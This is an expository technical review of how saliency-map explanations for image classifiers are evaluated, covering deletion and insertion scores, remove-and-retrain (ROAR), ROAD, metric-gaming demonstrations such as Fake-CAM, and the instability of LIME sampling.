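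An alternative is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. Picard and colleagues object with a well-known example, a classifier that recognizes huskies or wolves by the snow behind them. If a faithful map ranks the snow first, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. If another map ranks the animal first, the inpainting model may replace the animal with snow too, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses. In another example, one map removes random pixels and another removes pixels in a more orderly pattern. The inpainted pictures look so similar that both maps would get the same deletion score.

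Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, are more favourable to inpainting. They replaced randomly chosen patches and tracked the probability of the original class. The probability stayed highest when a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled in the patches. They interpret this as a sign of reliability, because the network can still use what remains of the original image.

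Picard and colleagues would count a similar result as a failure to remove information. The probability alone doesn't show whether the information was removed. If half of a dog is missing and the probability stays high, the network may be recognizing the dog from the remaining half, or the inpainter may have painted the other half back in.

Both groups agree that the effect of a replacement depends on the network. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s with different training. The one trained with extensive data augmentation, which alters training images in many ways, still recognized pictures after the average colour replaced most of their patches. The standard version did much worse. Judging by eye whether an altered image is acceptable cannot reveal this difference.

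Picard and colleagues therefore generate a separate replacement image for each network:

choose x to minimize ‖h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the list of activations in the network's second-to-last layer. If all of these are zero, the last layer receives no evidence for any class and outputs only its fixed bias terms. To keep the image somewhat natural, they hold the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine where patterns appear. The images they obtained for nine networks look very different from one another.

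This replacement offered a better trade-off than the ordinary schemes. But that result follows partly from its design, because activations near zero lead to low class scores and also limit the measured distance to the training images. A half-deleted photograph combines parts of the original and the optimized image, and the optimization never evaluates such combinations. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimization may not find the best image. A better trade-off also doesn't by itself make the resulting ranking of saliency methods more accurate. Other researchers retrain the network on altered images so that such images resemble its training data, but this changes the model being tested.

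### Combining the two directions

Blücher and colleagues tried to make the ranking independent of the replacement. They built 40 versions of pixel flipping from five replacement schemes, four patch sizes and two networks, and ran each on 100 ImageNet images. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings of the same saliency methods. Removing the least important first produced 23. Three of the methods show how far the order can change:

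| Replacement | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from random training images | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Integrated Gradients moves from best to worst when either the replacement or the direction changes.

Their explanation starts from a random ranking. Let R be the area under its curve, which is the same on average in both directions. When the most important patches go first, a good method should have a smaller area than R, and the difference can be at most R. When the least important go first, it should have a larger area, and the difference can be at most 1 − R. With a harsh replacement, R might be 0.2, which leaves methods little room to differ in the first direction and plenty in the second. With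 gentle inpainting, R might be 0.7, which leaves more room in the first direction than in the second. In their experiments, the separation between methods correlated with R at 0.88 in the first direction and −0.92 in the second.

They therefore subtract one area from the other:

combined score = area with least important first − area with most important first

The symmetric relevance gain gives a random ranking a score of zero on average, and the room for improvement is always R + (1 − R) = 1. Samek and colleagues had defined nearly the same quantity in the appendix to their 2015 paper, but few researchers adopted it.

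The combined score reduced the number of rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. LRP's scores also became much more stable, with a variance of 0.0005 over the 40 versions, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate directions.

But the combined score does not resolve the conflict in the linear example. With zero as the replacement, ranking x1 first scores 5.25 − 3.75 = 1.5 and ranking x2 first scores −1.5. If the test instead lowers each feature by 0.5, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so ranking x2 first wins. Subtracting the areas corrects for how much each replacement lets the output change, but which feature ranks as more important still depends on the replacement.

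Picard and colleagues tested the combined score with 12 methods and ten replacement schemes, and found that the ranking still depended heavily on the scheme. They accept that the score brought some stability in the original study, but attribute this to a lack of schemes that remove much information. This explanation may be incomplete, because Blücher and colleagues did include patches from random training images, which made the network's confidence fall steeply. The number of methods probably matters too, because with 12 methods there are more close scores, so a small change is more likely to alter the ranking.

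### When the method and the test use the same masks

The paper that introduced RISE also introduced the deletion and insertion scores, and RISE won on both. On a ResNet-50, its deletion score was 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion score was 0.727, compared with 0.694 and 0.677. RISE masks parts of the image and records the output, and the deletion score does almost the same thing. Critics can therefore object that the test is circular, since it favors methods that measure the effect of masking. On a linear model, ranking pixels by the effect of setting them to zero gives exactly the optimal order for a deletion test that also sets pixels to zero.

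The reply is that this is what faithfulness to interventions means. If a user wants to know how the network would react if part of the picture were covered, a method that covers parts and records the reaction should beat one that estimates it from derivatives. Petsiuk and colleagues call their scores causal metrics because, they argue, removing the cause of a decision should change the decision. This defence is good when the user wants to know the effect of covering things up, but weaker when the user wants to know what the network relies on in ordinary photographs, because the test then depends on how the network responds to black patches it may never have seen in training.

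Masking doesn't guarantee a good score, either. Petsiuk and colleagues also tested ordinary occlusion with a sliding 64×64-pixel square. It came last on both scores and on both networks, behind Grad-CAM, which does no masking.

Blücher and colleagues measured how much a method gains from using the same replacement as the test. They computed Shapley values for patches with four different replacements and evaluated each version under all four. In six of eight comparisons, the Shapley values with the matching replacement did best, and in the other two they lost by a tiny margin. The main results use a test that fills gaps from the surrounding pixels with a standard inpainting algorithm:

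| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same replacement as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, worst mismatched replacement | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, same replacement as the test | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |

Using the same replacement as the test improved a method's score by at most 0.07, and even the version with the worst mismatch beat the other methods. PredDiff, which removes one patch at a time, scored slightly below LRP even though its replacement matched the test's. Blücher and colleagues find this reassuring, and it does show that a matching replacement is not enough to win.

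The experiment doesn't fully answer the charge of circularity, because it measures the advantage of a matching replacement but not the advantage of masking itself. Even the mismatched Shapley values came from covering patches and recording the output, as the test does. They also scored whole patches directly, whereas the researchers had to average the pixel scores of LRP and the gradient-based methods within each patch.

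### Maps that win without explaining anything

Some related masking scores are easy to exploit. Papers on Grad-CAM and its variants often use Average Drop and Average Increase. Both multiply the image by its saliency map, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, so that low-scoring pixels become dark. If y is the class score for the original image and o the score for the darkened one, then

Average Drop = average of 100 · max(0, y − o) / y

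and Average Increase is the percentage of images for which o is greater than y. A good map should have a low drop and a high increase.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, designed a useless map called Fake-CAM to expose the weakness. It gives every pixel a score of 1 except the one in the top left corner, which gets 0. Multiplying the image by this map leaves it almost unchanged, so the prediction hardly changes. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15% with VGG-16 and 0.38% with ResNet-50. The best genuine method, Score-CAM, had 26.13% and 8.61%. Fake-CAM had the lowest drop on all six networks they tested. Poppi and colleagues report that it also had the best Average Increase on all six, but in their own results Score-CAM did better on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

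Deletion and insertion are harder to game in this way because they use only the order of the pixels, and highlighting everything gives no useful order. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM's deletion score was 0.33, worse than the genuine methods' scores of 0.09 to 0.12. Insertion was less dependable, as Fake-CAM scored 0.36 on the same network, better than three of the five genuine methods, including Grad-CAM at 0.20. On the other five networks, Fake-CAM had the worst insertion score.

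As a repair, Poppi and colleagues proposed a score called ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two further measures. Coherency is high if the map stays the same when the method runs again on the darkened image. Complexity is high if the map highlights a lot of the image. With all three as fractions between 0 and 1,

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, which makes the middle term enormous and brings its ADCC close to zero.

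But a slightly different useless map still scores well on ADCC. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes HalfCAM, which gives every pixel 0.5 except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its complexity is therefore about 0.5, and it is perfectly coherent if those two pixels stay in place. If halving the brightness of the image lowers the class score by 10%, ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11), or about 0.73, which is close to the values Poppi and colleagues report for many genuine methods. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM had ADCC values comparable to those of real methods. It scored low on ARCC, a newer measure, and on ROAD, a removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels.

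### Training on the score

Fake-CAM and HalfCAM were deliberate demonstrations, but researchers also develop methods that seriously try to optimize deletion and insertion scores. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network, AHA, to produce maps with the best possible scores for a given classifier. This is difficult because both scores depend on sorting pixels by saliency. Small changes in a pixel's saliency usually leave the order unchanged until one abruptly alters it, so the derivative cannot guide training.

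AHA gets around this with a soft form of sorting, in which a region can partly occupy several ranks. Suppose region A is 80% in first place and 20% in second, and region B the reverse. The mask for the top region then hides 80% of A and 20% of B, and changes gradually as their saliency changes. Training minimizes

deletion − insertion + a penalty for isolated peaks

with both scores computed by running the frozen classifier on partly hidden images.

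Schinagl and colleagues rank regions of a grid during training, because ranking single pixels could teach AHA to exploit fine-grained artefacts and weaknesses of the classifier. They also vary the size and position of the grid at random. These precautions imply that a map can get a better deletion score by finding patterns that confuse the network, without finding the evidence it uses.

The evaluation of AHA used a vision transformer and the full ImageNet validation set, and averaged results over black, grey and blurred replacements. An optional refinement adjusts AHA for a few training steps on the image it has to explain.

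| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% |

TIS is a perturbation-based method that drops sets of patches from the transformer's input. MDA also optimizes deletion and insertion, but separately for each image, which took about 14 seconds per map, compared with 0.016 seconds for AHA without refinement. MDA beats Integrated Gradients on both deletion and insertion, but its Average Drop is more than twice as large. A method can therefore improve on the scores it optimizes and still do badly on a closely related one.

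AHA's improvement after refinement shows that the optimization works, but it is weak evidence that the maps are more faithful, because the refinement optimizes an approximation of the score used to evaluate them. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies and are sensitive to the replacement. They also report gains on three tests that AHA did not train on. Two of these, ROAD and a variant of deletion and insertion called MAS, still alter pixels according to their saliency. The third compares the maps with the outlines of objects, which measures plausibility.

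## Retraining after removal: scores below random, and the advantage of blurry maps

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained new networks on images altered in the same way as the test images, to separate the loss of important pixels from the effect of unfamiliar images. In this test, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

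### The procedure

1. Train a network on the original images and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times, and repeat everything with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

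A map scores better when the new networks are less accurate. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value carries no information only if the network has learned in training that it carries none.

They included two control rankings that don't depend on any network, one random and one from a Sobel edge filter. Saliency methods have access to the trained weights, so they should beat both. They tested 18 rankings, including the controls and several variants of each method, on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They made 540 altered datasets, half with the top-ranked pixels removed and half with only those pixels kept, and trained a ResNet-50 five times on each.

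Retraining makes a large difference even when pixels are removed at random. The network's accuracy was 76.68% on clean ImageNet images. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Since a tenth of the pixels was enough to classify most photographs, most of the drop in the ordinary deletion test came from the images being unfamiliar to the network.

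### Most methods near random, two far ahead

The two most successful methods are relatives of SmoothGrad. Let gₙ be a feature's score on the n-th noisy copy of the input, and ḡ the average over N copies, which is the SmoothGrad score. Then

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/N) · Σₙ gₙ²

VarGrad = (1/N) · Σₙ (gₙ − ḡ)²

SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus ḡ², the square of the average gradient, so the two methods give nearly the same scores when that average is small. Suppose one pixel's gradients on four noisy copies are 2, −2, 2 and −2, and another pixel's gradient is 1 on every copy. SmoothGrad gives the two pixels scores of 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 4 and 1, and VarGrad gives 4 and 0. Both new methods give a high score to a pixel whose gradients are large but keep changing sign.

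The table shows some of the ImageNet results. Lower accuracy is better when the top-ranked pixels are removed, and higher accuracy is better when only those pixels are kept.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
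| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.4% | 53.4% |

Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level of removal. Their figures support this except at 10% removal, where Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't improve the gradient or Integrated Gradients, although it requires computing 15 times as many maps.

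"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" calls the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad important progress but leaves explaining it to future work. It does note that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered over the image.

There are reasons to doubt that VarGrad is simply more faithful. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, whatever its weight. On ImageNet, VarGrad of the gradient had the best removal score, but models retrained on only its top 10% of pixels were less accurate than models retrained on a random 10%. On Birdsnap and Food-101, however, it beat random selection both when its top pixels were removed and when only they were kept.

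### A new network in place of the old one

Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy stays high, they acknowledge, the map may have chosen useless pixels, or the same information may be present elsewhere in the image. Partly for this reason, they test several levels of removal, expecting accuracy to drop suddenly once the last redundant copy is gone. They also warn against using ROAR on models that ignore some features, such as decision stumps, unless the ranking is recomputed after each retraining, because otherwise a random ranking can beat the best possible one.

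The other limitation is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network that the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognizes a bird species by its head, although the wings would work equally well. A faithful map ranks the head first. When ROAR removes the heads, the retrained network learns to use the wings and accuracy hardly changes, so the map scores poorly even though it was correct about the original network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes more generally that the retrained network is a surrogate, so conclusions about it may not apply to the original.

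Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data, and this experiment also illustrates the problem. They generated 16 features by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label y = 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise

Here z, η and ε are random, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain z, while all 16 contain the shared noise η. They fitted a least-squares model and removed features in the correct order of importance, in random order, and in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even in the worst order, but with retraining it stayed level in that order until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

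They take this as proof that ROAR recognizes a bad ranking and the ordinary deletion test does not. But a least-squares model can have a use for features that contain only noise. Take three features:

x1 = 2z + η, x2 = z + η, x3 = η

The model (x1 − x3)/2 recovers z exactly, and a least-squares fit would settle on it if each feature also had a little noise of its own. On its own, x3 contains no information about z, but the model uses it to cancel the noise in x1. Setting x3 to its mean of zero changes the output to z + η/2, which is less accurate. A model retrained without x3 would use x1 − x2, which also equals z, and lose no accuracy. The deletion test is therefore right that this model uses x3, and ROAR is right that a model can predict z equally well without it. The deletion test is the relevant one here because a saliency map is supposed to explain the model.

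### Below random, and still informative

A map that scores below random can still contain information about the model, as the results for keeping pixels show. On Birdsnap, where accuracy on clean images was 66.65%, networks trained on only the top 10% of pixels from Integrated Gradients reached 62.64%, compared with 37.24% for a random 10% and 44.81% for the edge filter's top 10%. Hooker and colleagues set the keeping test aside because most methods scored alike on it, but the comparison with random matters more here than the differences between methods.

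The lowest-ranked tenth of the image, which remains after the top 90% is removed, is also far more informative than a random tenth. On Birdsnap, retraining on it gave an accuracy of 60.30%, compared with 38.12% after random removal. Both ends of the ranking contain much information about the class, and a test that measures only the bottom end counts this against the method.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes the most negative ones last. Those pixels are often part of the object, because they are evidence for a similar class. In one of the paper's examples, the pixels with negative scores in a picture of a 7 form a 1.

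Removal can make such pixels more useful. Suppose a stroke appears in all 100 pictures of a 1 and in 50 of 100 pictures of a 7. In the original data, a third of the pictures with the stroke are 7s. ROAR deletes the stroke from the 1s, where its score is positive, and leaves it in the 7s, where its score is negative. In the altered data, every picture with the stroke is a 7. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that two classes share.

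They also show how a pixel can support a class and still get a negative score in a map. Most classifiers turn class scores into probabilities by comparing them. Suppose "cat" and "lynx" are the only two classes, and both have a score of 0 and so a probability of 0.5. A feature then adds 0.5 to the score for "cat" and 1.5 to the score for "lynx". The probability of "cat" falls to 0.27, so a map that explains this probability gives the feature a negative score, even though the feature raised the class score for "cat".

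Their experiments reproduce the pattern in Hooker and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.3% with 90% of the pixels removed at random. With Integrated Gradients, it was 79.5% after removing the top-ranked pixels, worse than random, and 83.9% after keeping only those pixels, much better than random. The same pattern appeared on MNIST and on STL-10, another set of small photographs, though the difference on removal was within the margin of error on STL-10.

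Hooker and colleagues' data support this explanation too. Squaring the scores, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores and ignores the sign, moved all three basic methods from slightly worse than random to slightly better. But they still did much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, so negative scores can't explain that gap.

To fix this, Cai and colleagues keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain only the last layer of the original network. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and the retrained model stays closer to the one the map explains because the other layers don't change. They also argue that the test ranks methods correctly because Integrated Gradients comes first, as they expect from theory. This argument is weaker, because a test chosen for favouring a method can't then serve as evidence for that method. They also fill the removed pixels with the reference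 input that Integrated Gradients uses, which may help it. Even so, Integrated Gradients did no better than random in either direction on an ImageNet transformer, so the test doesn't guarantee the expected result.

### What the gaps give away

A retrained network can also learn from the gaps left by removal. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with the mean colour. The retrained network can still classify the picture by the patch's position, so its accuracy stays perfect and the good map gets the worst possible score.

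They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ for the altered image,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test is meant to measure. The middle term is what the mask reveals by itself. The last term is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the gaps are easy to see, the whole mask can be recovered from the altered image, so the last term is zero and does not offset the middle one. In the left-or-right example the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the mask provides the full bit the retrained network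 needs even though the remaining pixels reveal nothing.

To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. For masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, it classified almost 80% of the test images correctly, against about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. A small additional network also identified, almost without error, which pixels had been replaced with the mean colour. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) likewise treats the outline of a masked object as a useful clue to its class.

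A random mask has no such outline, so the random control has an advantage over every method whose masks resemble the picture. The outline also helps explain why both ends of the Integrated Gradients ranking were so informative on Birdsnap, since the positions of the remaining pixels can trace the bird whichever end is kept.

### Hiding the mask

The remedy of Rong and colleagues is to make the gaps hard to see. Their noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to

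(1/6) · (sum of its 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of its 4 diagonal neighbours) + a little random noise

The weights add up to 1, and direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones. When a missing pixel's neighbours are also missing, each missing pixel contributes one equation, and the software solves the equations together. The noise prevents a network from recognizing replaced pixels because they exactly equal the weighted average of their neighbours.

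With half the pixels removed according to Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, retrained networks reached 74.95% accuracy when the mean colour filled the gaps and 67.52% with the new interpolated filling. Accuracy fell even though the interpolated pictures look more like the originals, which suggests that the networks had been using the mask itself to classify the images.

The new filling also changed which methods did best. In the same experiment, with up to half the pixels removed in order of importance, the variants of Integrated Gradients ranked as follows, from best to worst:

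- Mean colour: the plain method, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad.
- Noisy linear imputation: SmoothGrad, the plain method, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad.

With the new filling, SmoothGrad went from last to first, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods Hooker and colleagues had singled out, came last. Even with the mean colour, neither beat the plain method on these small pictures. For Guided Backpropagation, however, the squared and variance versions remained among the best with the new filling. Whether SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad outperform other methods therefore depends on the dataset, the filling and the underlying method.

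The new filling made the rankings of eight methods on CIFAR-10 agree much better across different versions of the test, as measured by rank correlation.

| Versions compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
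| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made so little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it. They call the resulting test ROAD, for remove and debias. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also avoids the surrogate problem because it tests the original network.

The improvement was smaller on Food-101, which has larger photographs. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81 in both removal orders. But without retraining, the agreement between rankings from removing the most important pixels first and rankings from removing the least important first fell from 0.32 with the mean colour to −0.03 with the new filling. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences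 could reverse the rankings. They also note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding important ones. This is a fair point, but it also makes agreement between the two orders limited evidence that a test is sound. Mumuni and Mumuni report that ROAD's results vary with the model, the dataset and the number of training epochs.

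ROAD works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes, because its filling relies on neighbouring pixels being alike.

### Blocks against scattered pixels

The similarity between neighbouring pixels also affects how much information removal takes away. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between directly adjacent pixels on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 between diagonal ones. If a test removes half of the pixels at random, only one missing pixel in 16 loses all four of its direct neighbours, so a retrained network can infer most of the missing content. When a test removes a solid block instead, every pixel inside the block loses all four.

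Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the difference with two controls that know nothing about any model. One removes random single pixels and the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs:

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
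| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

The random rectangle scores very well on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues compared every method with randomly chosen single pixels, which are a weak baseline for any map that marks connected regions. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, which could therefore account for much of their lead. The study can't show how much, because it didn't include random blocks as a baseline.

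Other researchers had already seen signs of this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* introduced a method with grainy maps and a variant with smooth ones, and only the smooth variant beat Grad-CAM under ROAR. The paper suggests that grainy maps leave parts of each feature visible to the retrained network. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that Grad-CAM did slightly better than their own method on CIFAR-10 only because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. The difference disappeared when they smoothed their own maps.

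### Better scores from blurring

Song and colleagues systematically tested the effect of smoothness. They either blurred finished maps slightly or applied max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3×3 square. Neither operation uses the image, the label or the network, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, neither can increase the information a map contains about the model for a given image.

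They applied blurring and max-pooling to nine kinds of map, including controls, on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels removed. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and max-pooling in 74. These counts don't measure the size of the change, and some of the differences were small. Results for Grad-CAM were mixed, probably because its maps are so coarse that further smoothing hardly changes them.

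They also measured each map's roughness by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring scores. Across the unprocessed maps, this measure alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy after retraining, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

A defender of ROAR could reply that blurring may improve a map even if it adds no information. Averaging several noisy measurements adds no information either, but the average is usually closer to the truth than a single measurement. If a grainy map is a faithful map plus noise, a slight blur could make its ranking of pixels more accurate, and the map would deserve a better score. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits how much information a map contains, not how accurately the map ranks pixels. The random rectangle is stronger evidence for a bias, since it contains no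 information about the model that blurring could reveal.

Song and colleagues also prove, using an example with two features, that a map can lose all its information about the model and still get a better score. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label be X1. The map marks one feature as the important one, and which one it marks varies at random with the model or the method. The features score (2, 1) if X1 is marked and (1, 2) if X2 is marked. ROAR removes the higher-scoring feature by setting it to zero.

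If the map names X1, the remaining input is (0, X2), which is useless for predicting the label. If it names X2, the remaining input is (X1, 0), which contains the answer. A retrained classifier sees a mixture of both cases:

- The input (1, 0) occurs a quarter of the time and always has the label 1.
- The input (0, 1) occurs a quarter of the time, and the classifier can only guess.
- The input (0, 0) occurs half the time and has the label 0 in three cases out of four.

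The retrained model's best possible accuracy is 0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.75 = 75%. Suppose we then process the map by replacing the first score with the sum of both, 3, and the second with slightly less than 3. The processed map is the same in every case, so it no longer shows which feature the original map scored higher. ROAR now always removes X1, which lowers accuracy to 50% and improves the map's ROAR score.

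The example proves that this can happen, but not that it usually does. Giving the second feature the slightly higher score would have been equally uninformative about the model, and accuracy would then have risen to 100%. The example does show that the score depends on which features contain information about the label. If a badly trained model relied on X2, a faithful map would highlight X2, and ROAR would give that map a worse score.

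ROAD does not remove the advantage of smooth maps. When Song and colleagues repeated the comparison using ROAD, blurring helped in 78 of 81 cases and max-pooling in 76. This is to be expected, because ROAD fills gaps by interpolation, which can restore a single missing pixel from its neighbours but has only distant pixels to use in the middle of a large hole.

### What a ROAR score is good for

Many researchers still consider the test strong. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing the half of the pixels its new method ranked highest lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, further than any competing method did. It concludes that the method identifies the features essential to the model's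 decisions most accurately. The result doesn't establish this, because a smoother map could produce the same drop in accuracy.

The test is better suited to answering questions about the data. If accuracy collapses after retraining, the removed regions held information about the class that the rest of the image could not replace. If accuracy stays high, either the remaining pixels or the outline of the gaps still indicates the class. This is useful for finding out, for example, whether a dataset can be classified from the background alone.

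A ROAR result is informative about a saliency method only when compared with a control whose masks are equally smooth. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to the score. For maps that mark whole regions, random blocks would be a fairer baseline than random pixels. A map can also be compared with itself. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) does this by training networks on images that show only the top-ranked pixels and on images that show only the bottom-ranked ones. When each set is half of the image, the two masks have the same outline, so they are equally smooth and their shapes reveal the same amount about the class. For gradients of ordinary networks, the two sets of images looked much alike. For networks trained to resist adversarial changes, the top-ranked pixels showed the shape of a fruit or the face of a monkey, and the bottom-ranked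 pixels often left these out.

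## Perturbation-based methods: masked inputs, sampling noise and limits proved for SHAP

Removing parts of images causes problems for the deletion, insertion and ROAR tests. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP also remove parts of images to make their maps, so many of the objections to the tests apply to these methods too. RISE, LIME and the practical versions of SHAP also choose their masks at random, so two runs on the same image and network can give different maps.

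### Why two runs of LIME disagree

For images, LIME usually scores regions called superpixels, which group neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Each random mask hides about half the regions, and LIME gives more weight to masks that leave most of the image visible when it fits the linear model.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten random seeds on a ResNet-18 and 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared the 20 highest-scoring regions from each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in either. Even with more than 2,000 masks, the index was only about 0.4, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 regions.

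They trace the instability to the weights. A mask that hides m regions has the weight

π = exp(−m/σ²), where σ is 0.25 by default for images

With 20 regions, a typical mask hides ten of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A mask that hides only one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. Only two masks in 100,000 hide one region or none, so a run with 1,000 masks has a 2% chance of including such a mask. The weighted errors therefore add almost nothing to the sum that LIME minimises, and the penalty Ω, which pulls all scores towards zero, dominates. By this formula, the ranking mostly reflects whichever mask hid the fewest regions.

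One remedy is to build the weights into the sampling. Tan and colleagues keep each region visible with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and then count all masks equally. They report stable maps with only 200 to 400 masks at the default σ. But at that setting, the formula gives a region only about a one in ten million chance of being hidden in each draw. If the formula is taken literally, a run with 400 masks would almost always consist of 400 copies of the intact image. All regions would then get the same score, so the maps would be stable but show nothing about the network. The results for larger σ are better evidence because the masks do hide regions, and there too the new sampling needed fewer masks than LIME.

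Their other version adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions, so it needs no replacement value. They show that fitting a linear model to noisy copies of the pixels gives SmoothGrad, so this version measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

Using more masks helps, but it takes more computing time. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests fixing the random seed, which makes LIME repeatable, but a different seed could still give a different map. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that running the model takes up most of LIME's computing time, so the obvious way to save time is to use fewer samples, which makes the inconsistency worse. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that repeated LIME runs with 1,000 samples, on a small set of named measurements, ranked different features as most important. Its own method chose the same top four features in all 20 repetitions, but it uses a statistical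 test to decide how many samples are enough, which Tan and colleagues say greatly increases the computing time.

### How the choice of regions changes the answer

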